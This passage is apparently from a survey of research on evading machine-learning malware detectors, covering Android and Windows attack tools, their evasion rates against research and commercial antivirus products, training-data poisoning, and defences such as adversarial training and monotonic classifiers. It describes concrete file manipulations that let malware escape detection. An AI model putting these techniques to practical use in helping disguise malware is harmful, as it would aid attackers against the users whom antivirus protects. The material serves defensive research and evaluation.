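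Jung and colleagues found no sign of dynamic analysis either. They attributed this to VirusTotal, where engines have to return a verdict within minutes. Antivirus products installed on phones, or vendors' own laboratories, may use slower methods that the experiment could not test. The team listed tests of Google's app scanner and standalone products as future work.

They also asked three companies whose engines had performed well how they did it. Two did not reply. The third, WhiteArmor, said only that it used "composite models", which could mean machine learning, hand-written rules or both.

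### How the engines responded

Submitting thousands of copies of real malware lets antivirus companies study them. To avoid this, AVPASS's imitation mode queries the engines with an almost empty app that contains only the features under test. In May 2017, imitations with two to seven features averaged 6.2 detections, compared with 8 for fully altered malware.

By 17 May 2017, after 15,000 to 20,000 queries, the engines had begun to flag the blank "HelloWorld" template app as malicious. By 19 July, the team had observed that antivirus companies were sharing the signature.

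This response interfered with the experiment because, once an engine flags the empty template, a detection no longer shows that the added feature triggered it. Results from before and after the change are not comparable. Flagging the template was also a false positive, because the blank app was harmless. An engine that automatically creates signatures from suspicious submissions could likewise start flagging other harmless material that appears in many of them.

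Jung and colleagues proposed three defences. The first is to add a "not valid" verdict alongside malicious and benign. An engine could return it for an app that is mostly empty or plainly artificial, so that the attacker learns nothing about the feature under test. It would be difficult to recognise such apps without also rejecting legitimate ones that are small or heavily protected.

A second proposal is to use more features. With 14 groups instead of seven, a full factorial experiment would need 16,384 variants per app instead of 128, though an attacker could still estimate the main effects by testing a selected fraction of them. Using more features could raise the number of false positives, a trade-off the slides mention.

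The third defence would have VirusTotal, as the intermediary, detect suspicious patterns of queries and penalise the sender. This would work well against AVPASS, whose tens of thousands of related submissions are conspicuous, but much less well against newer attacks that need few queries. Scano and colleagues limited their attack to 10 queries on VirusTotal. *REPLICANT* (2026) needed an average of 7.4 queries per app against research detectors, because most of the learning is done beforehand on a surrogate model.

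The team also considered reversing the alterations. DeGuard, a tool that predicts the original names in an Android program, recovered 70% of class names when AVPASS had not hidden the API calls, but it could not undo the other changes. Running the app is more promising, because the app must decrypt its strings and never executes the unused calls. Intel was developing a detection platform that combined static and dynamic analysis, and the team said that emulating an app revealed some of what AVPASS had hidden.

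### Attacks on known learned models

In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked MaMaDroid and Drebin, two detectors known to use machine learning. MaMaDroid represents an app by the share of calls from each group of functions that goes to every other group.

For example, if 4 of 10 calls from one group lead to network functions, the corresponding feature is 0.4. Adding 10 calls from the same group to harmless functions lowers it to 0.2, although the original 4 calls are still there. Chen and colleagues calculated which additional calls would move the features towards a benign verdict, then added them to the app's code. They only added calls, because removing any could have broken the malware.

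They trained the detectors on malware from 2010 to 2012 and benign apps from 2014, and set aside 1,000 malicious apps for the attack. Their evasion rate is the share of all 1,000 apps that went undetected, including those the detector missed before the attack. The random-forest version of MaMaDroid that grouped functions into 11 broad families missed 4% before the attack, so excluding those apps would reduce the denominator only slightly.

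The attacks were more successful when the attacker knew more about the detector. An attacker who knew the features and training data and could query the detector for labels had a success rate of 100% against three versions of MaMaDroid and 83% against a nearest-neighbour version. For the random forest, this took an average of 55 added calls. An attacker who knew only the features used a different method and succeeded 58% to 91% of the time. Against Drebin, the success rate was 99% with the most knowledge, after adding an average of 3.5 features, and 60% with the least. The abstract says that detection fell to 0% for both detectors, which is accurate only for the settings most favourable to the attacker.

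Some of the success against MaMaDroid came from a design flaw. MaMaDroid grouped functions by the beginning of their names, so functions the attacker had invented could pass for Android's own. A filter that accepts only genuine Android functions would prevent this. When Chen and colleagues used only additions that would get through such a filter, the best-informed attacker still reached 96% or more on three versions, but fell from 83% to 58% on the nearest-neighbour version.

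Chen and colleagues also tried two defences. One, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. When these made up 1% of the training data, the F-measure for malware rose from 64% to 82.5% on a test set that was half altered malware. The F-measure combines precision with the share of malware found. This defence depends on knowing the attack in advance.

The other defence split the training data or the features among ten classifiers and combined their verdicts. It cut evasion from 90% to between 40% and 59% when the attacker could not query the detector. It was ineffective against an attacker who could, so it would do little to protect an online service that answers unlimited queries.

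#### The test on 170,000 apps

Pierazzi and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2019 on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious. They gave the attacker full knowledge of two detectors, Drebin and a hardened version of it called Sec-SVM. Drebin adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app, so a few heavily weighted features can decide the verdict. Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight, which forces an attacker to change more features.

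The attack copied sections of code from benign apps into malware. It chose sections whose features the classifier associated with benign apps, and placed each behind a condition that is never true, so the added code should never run. The attacker first measured all the features each section would bring, including unwanted ones, then added the most useful sections until the classifier's score fell far enough. Each section could add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous, because a long list of permissions would look suspicious.

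The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any were altered, Drebin detected 5,330 (about 90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (about 69%), so the hardening reduced detection. The attack evaded both classifiers on every app that the software could rebuild. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, as its designers intended, but this hardly increased the attacker's work because one copied section can carry many features. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's protection.

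The result is better evidence about the classifiers' scores than about working malware. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that altered apps installed and started on an emulator. When Scano and colleagues tried the released code on 100 apps, it built only four against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the four ran properly. After two repairs, the code could build every app, and none of the 50 they examined crashed. But only 32 of the 50 (according to the results table) or 38 (according to the text) kept the same record of function calls.

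Some of these failures may come from differences between the software versions the two teams used. The repaired attack also made many more changes than Scano and colleagues' own method, modifying an average of 914 components per app compared with fewer than 9.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations have set stricter conditions. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the rules of a competition for robust Android detectors. In one track, the organisers tested a detector's robustness only if its false positive rate was 1% or lower. They measured how much malware it caught after an attacker changed 0, 25, 50 and 100 features, and ranked entrants by the result at 100 features. In a second track, the attacker altered real apps without knowing the model or its features.

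In 2026, Scano and colleagues attacked four research detectors, assuming the attacker could read their scores. On apps from 2018, the attack had an average success rate of 96% with 10 queries per app. On apps from 2020 to 2022, where they tested three of the detectors, the average was 85%. APIGraph, which treats functions with similar purposes as equivalent, was the most resistant. The attack evaded it 66% of the time with 10 queries and 85% with 40, or about 78% after correcting for apps that lost some of their behaviour.

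*REPLICANT* gave the attacker less information, revealing only the final label and allowing at most 20 queries per app. Its attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program practises on a surrogate to learn which pieces of benign code to add and when a query is worth making. The tests covered seven detectors and used malware that all seven had initially detected, taken from a collection of 224,965 apps dated 2021 to 2024.

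When the surrogate had the same design as the target, 96.6% of the malware evaded detection. Across all combinations of surrogate and target, the average evasion rate was 78.8%, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack. Choosing the additions at random achieved 59.4%. The learned strategy therefore helped, but an attacker with the same collection of benign code could achieve most of the evasion without it.

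Tests with weak attacks can make a detector look more robust than it is. With a matching surrogate, the three earlier attacks evaded the DRMD detector between 14.5% and 34% of the time, while the new attack evaded it 90.2% of the time.

These rates probably overstate how much working malware would get through. *REPLICANT* calculates in advance how each addition changes the features and runs the attack on those features, assuming that the added code leaves the app's behaviour intact. Scano and colleagues' tests cast doubt on that assumption for code copied from other apps.

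In *REPLICANT*, the detectors misclassified 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 when two VirusTotal detections were enough to label an app malicious. Requiring four detections removed many of the harder cases and lowered the rate to 46.9%. It also raised the attack's average success rate from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because the surrogate models became better predictors of the targets' behavior.

Adversarial training gave substantial protection under favourable conditions. Detectors trained on examples from the new attack kept the success rates of both that attack and an older one below 17%, even though the attackers had full knowledge of the model. Training on examples from the older attack left detectors more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection weakened when attackers could use additions that the defender had not used in training.

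Keeping a detector up to date can also weaken this protection. *REPLICANT* found that ordinary retraining on newly labelled apps restored detection of current malware but reduced robustness to altered malware. Generating adversarial examples from the new malware preserved both, but required repeating part of the adversarial training at each update.

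## MalwareGym and secml-malware: automated attacks on Windows malware classifiers

MalwareGym and secml-malware are open-source tools that automatically alter malicious Windows programs and test the altered versions on a classifier. MalwareGym trains a program to choose the alterations, while secml-malware treats the choice as a numerical optimisation problem. Most published results date from 2018 to 2022 and concern two research classifiers, EMBER and MalConv.

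### The two usual targets

EMBER is a public dataset from the security company Endgame, and researchers also use the name for the classifier Endgame trained on it. The classifier uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its features are engineered, meaning that people decided what to measure. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with 2,381 features. These features cover the file's sections (the blocks that hold code and data) and the functions it imports, as well as the header, text and byte values already mentioned for EMBER2024.

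MalConv classifies files from their raw bytes rather than from engineered features. It reads the first 1 or 2 megabytes of a file, depending on the version, and replaces each byte with eight numbers learned during training. A neural network then detects patterns across these numbers and outputs the probability that the file is malicious.

Demetrio and colleagues tested both classifiers on 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign programs before attacking them. The trees detected 95% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. MalConv detected only 69%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

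An attacker can try to evade a static classifier by changing the many parts of a Windows program that don't affect how it runs. Every program file still begins with a header for DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, and modern Windows uses only a few bytes of it. Compilers leave empty gaps inside the file, section names are largely arbitrary, and Windows ignores bytes added after the last section.

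Text copied from a benign program to the end of a malicious one changes the byte counts and strings that EMBER measures. It also fills part of MalConv's input that would otherwise be blank. If the malware is already longer than MalConv's input limit, however, the network does not process the added text.

### MalwareGym: learning which changes to make

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, built MalwareGym as an environment for reinforcement learning. Each malicious file is a game, and the program that plays it is called the agent. One turn goes as follows:

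1. The agent receives the state, a list of 2,350 numbers that describes the current file.
2. It chooses an action from a fixed set of changes. It can rename a section, for example, add an import that the program never uses, append bytes, or pack the file, which means compressing it inside another program that unpacks it when it runs.
3. The environment makes the change and submits the file to the classifier, which takes one query.
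4. The agent receives a reward of 10 if the classifier calls the file benign and 0 if it still detects it.

The game stops at the first evasion or after ten changes. Anderson and colleagues allowed 50,000 changes in total to train each agent.

An early change may bring no reward but make a later one succeed. The agent therefore learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards, *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the file evades detection on the third change, for a reward of 10, the first change has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

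Limiting the agent to ten changes makes it easier to tell which change caused an evasion. It also discourages the agent from adding one section after another, which defeated the classifier in early trials but would be easy for a defender to recognise.

Anderson and colleagues randomized the details of most changes. For example, the agent can choose to rename a section, but the environment picks the new name at random from a list of names found in benign files. This reduces a huge number of possible changes to a few dozen, but it also means the agent can't learn which names work.

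The target was an early relative of the EMBER classifier, trained on 100,000 files, with a false positive rate of about 1% and a detection rate of about 90%. Anderson and colleagues trained one agent on each of four malware collections and tested it on 200 new files, leaving out any that the classifier already missed. The agents evaded detection with 24% of a mixed collection, 19% of an adware family, 12% of the ransomware and 10% of a family called Virut.

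Random changes had evasion rates of 23%, 18%, 9% and 9%. The largest difference between the trained agents and random changes, on ransomware, was about six files, so there is little evidence that training raised the evasion rate. The agents did tend to need fewer changes. Anderson and colleagues also expected their rates to be overestimates, because the agent used features similar to the classifier's to represent each file.

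Packing was the most common successful change in three of the four collections. Two years later, Demetrio and colleagues applied the same packer, UPX, to 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs and tested them on the released EMBER trees and MalConv. Packing barely lowered the malware's scores, but it raised those of the benign programs. Demetrio and colleagues suggested that the training data contained many packed malicious files and few packed benign ones. A change that defeats one classifier may therefore raise a file's malware score on a later one.

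The MalwareGym team chose changes that should preserve the malware's behaviour, but when they ran ten of the altered files in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format in ways that Windows tolerates but that cause editing software to damage the file.

MalwareRL, a later extension of MalwareGym, kept the same loop and added more ready-made targets, including MalConv.

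### MAB-Malware: a simpler search

Song, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *MAB-Malware* that MalwareGym made the agent's task needlessly hard. The agent had to learn sequences of changes, although most changes have the same effect in any order. It could learn to add a section but not what to put in it. When a file evaded detection after eight changes, MalwareGym credited all eight, although Song and colleagues found that usually only one or two had mattered.

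MAB-Malware treats the search as a stateless multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each "machine" is a change and its content, such as a new section filled with a particular extract from a benign program.

The tool chooses a machine by Thompson sampling. It keeps two numbers for each machine, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. Before every change, it draws a random value for each machine from a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose average is α/(α + β), and plays the machine with the highest value.

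Suppose one machine has had 8 successes and 12 failures. Its distribution is Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. A new machine has the distribution Beta(1, 1), in which all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If these are the only two machines, the tool picks the new one about 59% of the time. If the new one then fails five times in a row, that falls to about 6%. The tool therefore tries new content often at first, but soon picks it only rarely if it keeps failing.

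When a file evades the classifier, MAB-Malware removes the changes one at a time and resubmits the file to see which ones it needed. It then tries to shrink the remaining changes, for example by replacing a full section with one that holds a single byte. Only the changes that remain after this clean-up earn credit. Any new content among them becomes its own machine, so the tool can reuse it on other malware. In the published algorithm, submissions during the clean-up do not count towards the limit on attempts, so the total number of queries can exceed that limit.

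Song and colleagues compared three tools on the same 5,000 malicious programs and copies of the classifiers, apparently with 60 attempts per file. MAB-Malware evaded MalConv with 97.7% of the detected files and EMBER with 74.4%. GAMMA, the main query-based attack in secml-malware, reached 63.6% and 50.0%. MalwareGym had the lowest rates, which were almost identical with and without learning.

Each tool has its own set of changes, so this comparison does not show how much the search method contributed. Song and colleagues therefore also tried several search methods with MAB-Malware's changes. The bandit method did much better than random choice, while a method that looked for good sequences barely did better than random choice. This supports their argument that the order of changes hardly matters.

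They also applied single changes from MAB-Malware and MalwareGym to 50 programs and compared the programs' behaviour before and after. MAB-Malware's changes preserved behaviour in 217 of 225 tests (96%), and MalwareGym's in 93 of 253 (37%). MalwareGym's 37% is far below the eight in ten that Anderson and colleagues found, perhaps because a program can run without doing everything it did before. The 37% can't be used to correct MalwareGym's evasion rates because the test left out packing, MalwareGym's most successful change.

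Later work suggests that reinforcement learning can evade malware classifiers more often than MalwareGym's first results implied. *MERLIN* (2022) reports evasion rates of 100% against MalConv and 67% against EMBER with a method that learns the value of each change. A method that adjusts the agent's choices directly raised the rate against EMBER to 74.2%.

### secml-malware: manipulations and an optimiser

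MalwareGym and MAB-Malware each offer one search method. *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) is a Python library that collects many published attacks, along with copies of MalConv and the EMBER trees to test them on. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes the library's design, which divides an attack into two parts.

An attack combines a set of practical manipulations with an optimiser. Practical manipulations are changes that preserve a program's function and have adjustable settings. For example, a manipulation might append bytes to a program, with the number and values of the bytes as its settings. The optimiser searches for the settings that best mislead the classifier. A tester can change either the manipulation or the optimiser while keeping the other fixed, to find out which one accounts for a result.

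GAMMA shows what the optimiser tries to achieve. It adds content from benign programs to malware and looks for the mixture that minimises

*F*(*s*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *s*) + λ*C*(*s*)

within a fixed number of queries. Here *x* is the original malware, *s* lists how much of each piece of benign content to add, and *x* ⊕ *s* is the altered program. The classifier's malware score is *f*, the number of added bytes is *C*(*s*), and λ sets the price of each byte. Other attacks in the same framework replace the penalty with a fixed cap on the size of the change.

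Adding a million bytes incurs a penalty of only 0.001 when λ is 10⁻⁹, but 1,000 when λ is 10⁻³. The score can't exceed 1, so the optimiser mainly lowers the score at the first setting and does little except reduce the size at the second. Demetrio and colleagues tried both settings on the EMBER trees by adding new sections to 500 malicious programs, with about 500 queries for each. With λ at 10⁻⁹, the classifier still detected 14% of the programs, and the average addition was 1,227 kilobytes. With λ at 10⁻³, it detected 57%, and the average addition was 356 kilobytes.

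#### Gradients and queries

An attacker with full access to MalConv can use its gradient. The optimiser computes how the eight numbers representing each byte would have to change to lower the score, picks the byte value whose eight numbers come closest, and repeats. This doesn't work on EMBER's trees because their score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and stays flat in between, so it has no useful gradient.

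Query-based search works on both classifiers. GAMMA's genetic algorithm starts with ten random mixtures of benign content and submits the resulting files. It then combines and varies the best mixtures until it runs out of queries or stops making progress.

GAMMA can also work from labels alone. It then assigns a score of zero to files the classifier classifies as benign and infinity to those it detects, which rules out every detected version. The optimiser only has to shrink the additions in the versions that evade detection. In the test on the EMBER trees, the classifier still detected 21% of files when GAMMA used labels alone and 22% when it used scores with a medium penalty per byte, but the label-only attack made larger additions (830 kilobytes against 643). Hiding the score from users would therefore have done little to stop this attack.

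Demetrio and Biggio ran several attacks on MalConv with both kinds of search. MalConv initially detected all of the test files, so each evasion rate below is 100% minus the detection rate they report after the attack.

| Change to the file | Gradient, 50 steps | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting part of the unused DOS header | 72% | 58% |
| Extending that header | 95% | 90% |
| Inserting bytes before the first section | 20% | 35% |
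| Appending bytes at the end | 55% | 0% |
| Appending benign content (GAMMA) | not tested | 88% |

Knowing the gradient usually helped, but the choice of content mattered more. The query-based search never succeeded when it had to find its own bytes to add to the end of the file. With extracts from benign programs, it evaded MalConv with 86% of the files after 10 queries. Appending benign content was also MAB-Malware's most useful change against both research classifiers. Demetrio and Biggio do not say how many files they used, so small differences in the table may mean little.

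The library's developers rely on the design of the manipulations to preserve behaviour, and they did not run the altered files in these experiments. They explain that running a file after every query is slow and that some malware behaves differently when it detects a test environment. But MalwareGym's broken files also came from changes that should have been harmless, so it would still be worth running a sample of the final files.

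Besides appended content and added sections, the 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* covers attacks that generate the added bytes with a neural network and attacks that replace a program's instructions with equivalent ones. Song and colleagues consider rewritten instructions especially hard to defend against. A defender can ignore whatever follows the last section, but can't easily tell which instructions an attacker has replaced.

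### Evasion towards a chosen type of software

The attacks described so far succeed if the classifier labels malware as benign. *Learning to Look Benign*, a study from May 2026, had the narrower goal of making malware look like a particular type of benign software. It used 3,799 Windows programs in six classes: office tools, development tools, multimedia software, security tools, administration tools and malware. The only features were the functions each program imports, recorded as present or absent.

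The attacker in this study knows the features and has similar training data but can't see inside the detector. A second classifier, trained only on benign software, picks the benign category that a malware sample most resembles. A neural network then scores every missing import from 0 to 1 by how much it would help the sample pass as that category. The attack adds the highest-scoring imports and never removes any. Training the network required a gradient, which the detector could not supply because part of it consists of decision trees, so the team used the gradient of a surrogate neural network.

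Before the attack, the detector caught 87.5% of the malware. It caught 30% after the attack added 20 imports and 5% after it added 50. Adding the 20 most common imports of the chosen category lowered detection to 69%, and adding 20 random imports left it at 87%, so the attack's success depended largely on which imports were added. These figures are averages over 20 repetitions with about 100 malware samples each, and results varied widely between repetitions.

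The study's 70% evasion rate for malware with 20 added imports includes samples that the detector had missed from the start. Among those it had detected, the rate was about 66%.

With 20 or more added imports, about 99% of the samples that escaped detection landed in the intended category. The attack always aims for the category that the malware already resembles, which makes a high rate easier to reach. When the team added imports at random, few extra samples escaped, but 78% to 87% of those that did also landed in the intended category. The study does not show that an attacker could pass off any malware as a program of their choice, such as an office tool.

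All of these results come from feature vectors rather than working programs. The team did rebuild ten real files, adding 50 imports to each, and upload them to VirusTotal. They explain why the rebuilt files should still work but do not report running them.

### Results on commercial products

Three of the attacks reduced detections on VirusTotal, although none had trained on the engines there. Anderson and colleagues reported that the median number of detections for their mixed collection fell from 54 to 26 of 65 engines. Random changes lowered it further, to 16. They did not systematically test the behaviour of these files, and an engine might fail to flag a file because the changes had broken it.

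Demetrio and colleagues submitted 200 malicious programs to 70 antivirus engines before and after GAMMA had altered them to evade EMBER. The average number of engines that detected each program fell from 46.6 to 34.5. As a control, they added 50 kilobytes of random bytes to each original, which lowered the average to 40.8, so almost half the drop needed no optimisation.

The random-byte control also helps distinguish products with similar detection rates under GAMMA. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 85.5% with random bytes and to 30.5% with GAMMA, so the benign content clearly mattered. Another's fell from 85% to 46% with random bytes, and GAMMA lowered it only slightly further, to 43.5%. That product may have relied on exact matches, as many of the Android engines in the AVPASS study did.

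On average, 48.7 of about 71 VirusTotal engines detected each of the ten files from *Learning to Look Benign* before the attack, and 22.3 did afterwards. The test had no control, and rebuilding a file this way adds two sections and redirects every original import, which could reduce detections even without the chosen imports. VirusTotal results also can't show whether a product mistook the malware for the intended type of software.

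Song and colleagues directly attacked three leading antivirus programs installed on virtual machines, testing 1,000 malicious files on their static scanners. MAB-Malware's evasion rates were between 32% and 48%. On two products it did 8 to 9 percentage points better than random changes, and on the third there was almost no difference.

The attack mostly needed to append a large amount of benign content to evade EMBER and MalConv, but a tiny change was sometimes enough to evade the commercial products, such as adding a one-byte section or changing one letter of a section's name. Changing a single byte let 33 of the files evade one product, 32 evade another and 3 evade the third. Song and colleagues suggest that vendors use such simple features because they are fast and cause few false positives.

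Fewer than 7% of the MAB-Malware files that evaded a research classifier also evaded a commercial product, and fewer than 7% transferred in the other direction. This seems to conflict with GAMMA's success on VirusTotal. The results probably differ because MAB-Malware keeps only the few changes needed to evade one classifier, while GAMMA leaves hundreds of kilobytes of benign content in each file.

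A static scanner is only one part of an antivirus product, so Song and colleagues also altered 30 ransomware programs and ran them. Two of the three products blocked them. The third product let all 30 encrypt the computer's files when offline, but detected every one when it could use the vendor's online service. For those first two products, the static evasion rate greatly overstates the risk to a user.

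*MERLIN* reports a higher rate of 70% against one well-known commercial antivirus product, up from 30% with its weaker learning method.

### Which results can be compared

The table gives the main result of each experiment. The last four rows concern commercial products.

| Attack | Target | Malware samples | Budget per file | Result | Behaviour check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareGym | Early boosted trees | Up to 200 in each of four sets | 10 changes | 10–24% evaded | 8 of 10 files ran |
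| MAB-Malware | EMBER | 5,000 | 60 attempts | 74.4% evaded | 96% of single changes preserved behaviour |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 5,000 | 60 attempts | 97.7% evaded | As above |
| GAMMA, adding sections | EMBER | 500 | 500 queries | 14% still detected | By design only |
| GAMMA, adding sections | MalConv | 500 | 500 queries | 4% still detected | By design only |
| secml-malware, extending the header | MalConv | Not stated | 50 gradient steps | 95% evaded | By design only |
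| *Learning to Look Benign* | Import-based detector | About 100 per repetition | 20 added imports | 70% of all malware undetected | Feature vectors only |
| MAB-Malware | Three antivirus products | 1,000 | Repeated scans | 32–48% evaded | As for MAB-Malware above |
| MalwareGym | VirusTotal | Up to 200 (mixed set) | No queries | Median detections 54 to 26 | As for MalwareGym above |
| GAMMA | VirusTotal | 200 | No queries | Average detections 46.6 to 34.5 | By design only |
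| *Learning to Look Benign* | VirusTotal | 10 | No queries | Average detections 48.7 to 22.3 | None reported |

The VirusTotal rows count engines per file, not evasion rates, so they can't be compared with the other rows. They also can't be ranked against each other, because the malware and the engines differed. *Learning to Look Benign* differs from the other research results because it used its own detector, did not alter working programs and counted malware the detector had missed from the start.

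GAMMA's two results on research classifiers also need converting to evasion rates. If the 500 samples were typical of the collection they came from, the EMBER trees detected about 475 of them before the attack and 70 afterwards, an evasion rate of 85%. For MalConv, the numbers would be about 345 and 20, or 94%.

Even after conversion, these rates aren't comparable with those for MAB-Malware. In the direct comparison by Song and colleagues, GAMMA evaded MalConv with only 63.6% of files. They gave GAMMA labels but no scores, and probably fewer queries, but neither limit seems to explain the gap, because 30 queries with labels alone reduced MalConv's detection rate to 4% in GAMMA's original tests. The difference more likely comes from the choice of malware, the benign content or the copy of MalConv.

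The direct comparison is still the best evidence on which tool is stronger, though it comes from the developers of MAB-Malware, which won. Because it compares whole tools, it doesn't show how much of MAB-Malware's lead comes from its search and how much from its larger set of changes. *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (Spencer, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists only two changes shared by secml-malware and MAB-Malware, adding a section and appending bytes. It proposes separating the two effects by testing both tools on the same copy of MalConv with only one change enabled at a time.

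## Defending Windows malware classifiers: retraining and certified guarantees

Defenders can also use tools that alter malware to produce training data for a classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published in May 2026, presents two collections of altered Windows malware for this purpose. One contains 44,347 files labelled by malware family, and the other contains 33,596 labelled by type, such as trojan or spyware. Their reported evasion rates against the 2018 EMBER classifier are 98.35% and 92.20%, respectively.

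### How the team selected the files

The team ran five generators, including MAB-Malware and GAMMA, in six configurations and kept at most one altered version of each original. They chose the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring files no more than 1.5 times the original's size. If none of those evaded EMBER, they accepted larger ones, up to 25 megabytes.

The rates therefore describe the best of up to six attempts, chosen with the same classifier that then measured the result. If six attacks each succeeded independently on 40% of files, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95% of them. Real attacks probably fail on many of the same files, so choosing the best attempt would raise the rate less, but 98.35% is still not the evasion rate of any single tool.

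Both rates cover only files that EMBER detected before alteration. After alteration, it missed 18,441 of 18,750 such files in the family collection and 23,239 of 25,204 in the type collection. Counting only these files is standard, but it excludes most of the family collection, because EMBER detected only about 42% of the originals. Of the 41,037 altered files that EMBER missed in that collection, it had also missed 22,596 before alteration. It detected another 3,001 files only after they were altered.

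The team also set a strict threshold for EMBER, 0.871, to keep false positives below 0.1%. They based it on figures for the 2017 model, which they did not recheck on the 2018 model. The EMBER2024 classifier would be a more demanding test because it detected 97.6% of the family originals.

One generator, Pesidious, returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and an unchanged file 502 times. The team replaced these files where they could but did not run the altered malware, so other faults may remain.

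### Poisoning the training data

The same team used the collections to test what happens when altered malware enters the training data with the wrong label. They trained boosted-tree classifiers on EMBER features, adding altered malware until it made up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data, and varied how many of the added files were labeled benign. This simulates a company that labels new files with another classifier, which misses some of the altered malware.

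The family classifier missed 26.1% of the altered test files when its training data contained no mislabelled files, and 92.8% when 0.5% of the training data was mislabelled. In a training set of 100,000 files, 0.5% would be 500. These rates count all altered test files, including any whose originals the classifier would have missed.

The F-measure on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning. A defender would also have to test the classifier on correctly labelled altered malware.

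The effect may be so large because the same generators produced the training and test files. The generators leave recurring traces, such as content copied from the same benign programs, which the classifier can learn to associate with benign software. An attacker could exploit this by using one tool for both the poisoning and the later attack. The experiment is weaker evidence that the poisoning would help malware altered in other ways.

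The family classifier also generalized poorly, detecting only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. The team attributed the classifier's high score on its own test set partly to overfitting. The type classifier missed 72.9% of altered files even without poisoning.

An attacker still has to get the files labelled benign. That would be hard under a rule like EMBER2024's, which relies on many antivirus products. It would be much easier if a company used a single classifier to label files.

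After retraining, the family classifier generally missed fewer altered files when no more than 10% of the added malware was mislabelled, but more when at least 20% was. The team tested the retrained classifiers only on altered files they already had, so they did not test the improvement against adaptive attacks.

### Adversarial training as a repeated contest

A single round of adversarial training, with correctly labelled examples, may only teach the classifier to recognise one attack, and the attacker can then look for another. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, from April 2026, treats the contest as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one problem contains another:

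min over θ of the average of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ\*(θ)), *y*)

Here *f*_θ is a classifier with settings θ, *x* is a training file, *y* is its correct label and *L* measures the classifier's error. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for δ\*(θ), the function-preserving change that best misleads the current classifier. In the outer problem, the defender looks for settings that keep the error low despite that change.

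Solving this exactly would mean finding the best attack on every possible classifier. The team instead alternated between the two sides:

1. Train a classifier on the original files.
2. Run MAB-Malware on the training malware, with the current classifier as its target.
3. Add the successful alterations to the training data, labelled as malware, along with those from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the classifier and return to step 2, stopping when the attack finds little or nothing new.

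They tried this on three malware families, using 250 malicious and 250 benign files for each. The classifier was a random forest with EMBER features. After training, they ran MAB-Malware again on separate test malware against each classifier.

| Family | Measure | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | Evasion rate | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| | Average queries per success | 16 | 932 | No successes |
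| | Accuracy on unaltered files | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strab | Evasion rate | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| | Average queries per success | 31 | 80 | 3,118 |
| | Accuracy on unaltered files | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| DCRat | Evasion rate | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| | Average queries per success | 16 | 60 | No successes |
| | Accuracy on unaltered files | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The evasion rates here are the share of all malware submitted to the classifier that evaded detection. One round of retraining may not be enough. With DCRat, the attack found 155 successful alterations in each of three rounds before it ran out, so at first it simply found new alterations when the earlier ones were blocked.

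The samples are small, however. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files per family. If so, the 1.89% for Strab is one file, and the average of 3,118 queries comes from that single success. Even with zero successes in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%.

The test was adaptive in one important respect, because the attack targeted the final classifier and could adjust to its outputs. But the attack used the same tool as the training, so it made the same kinds of changes. *REPLICANT* found that training against an older attack on Android gave much less protection against a new one, and the same could happen here.

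Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose by eight percentage points, perhaps because the extra examples helped a classifier with so little training data. The false positive rates are less certain because some 50 benign files are too few to establish a rate below 1%. Strab's result implies about one false alarm among those files, or 2%, and the other two classifiers raised none.

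In a larger comparison, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) also found adversarial training effective. They trained classifiers on 24,000 files and attacked them with eight methods from secml-malware. Without protection, boosted trees using EMBER features withstood the attacks on 75% of the malware tested. After adversarial training, the tree-based classifiers withstood about 95% of attacks and were no worse at separating malware from benign files. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so longer attacks might succeed more often.

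### Features that an attacker can only increase

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against changes that weren't tried during training. Many guarantees developed for images cover only small changes, because large ones would be visible. Gimenez and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for malware, because victims don't look at a program's bytes. An attacker can add a megabyte of harmless data as long as the program still works.

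They instead define robustness by the changes available to the attacker. If a classifier flags a program *P*, it must also flag every program *P*′ that those changes can produce from *P*. Two conditions together guarantee this:

- No available change can lower any feature.
- The classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the malware score.

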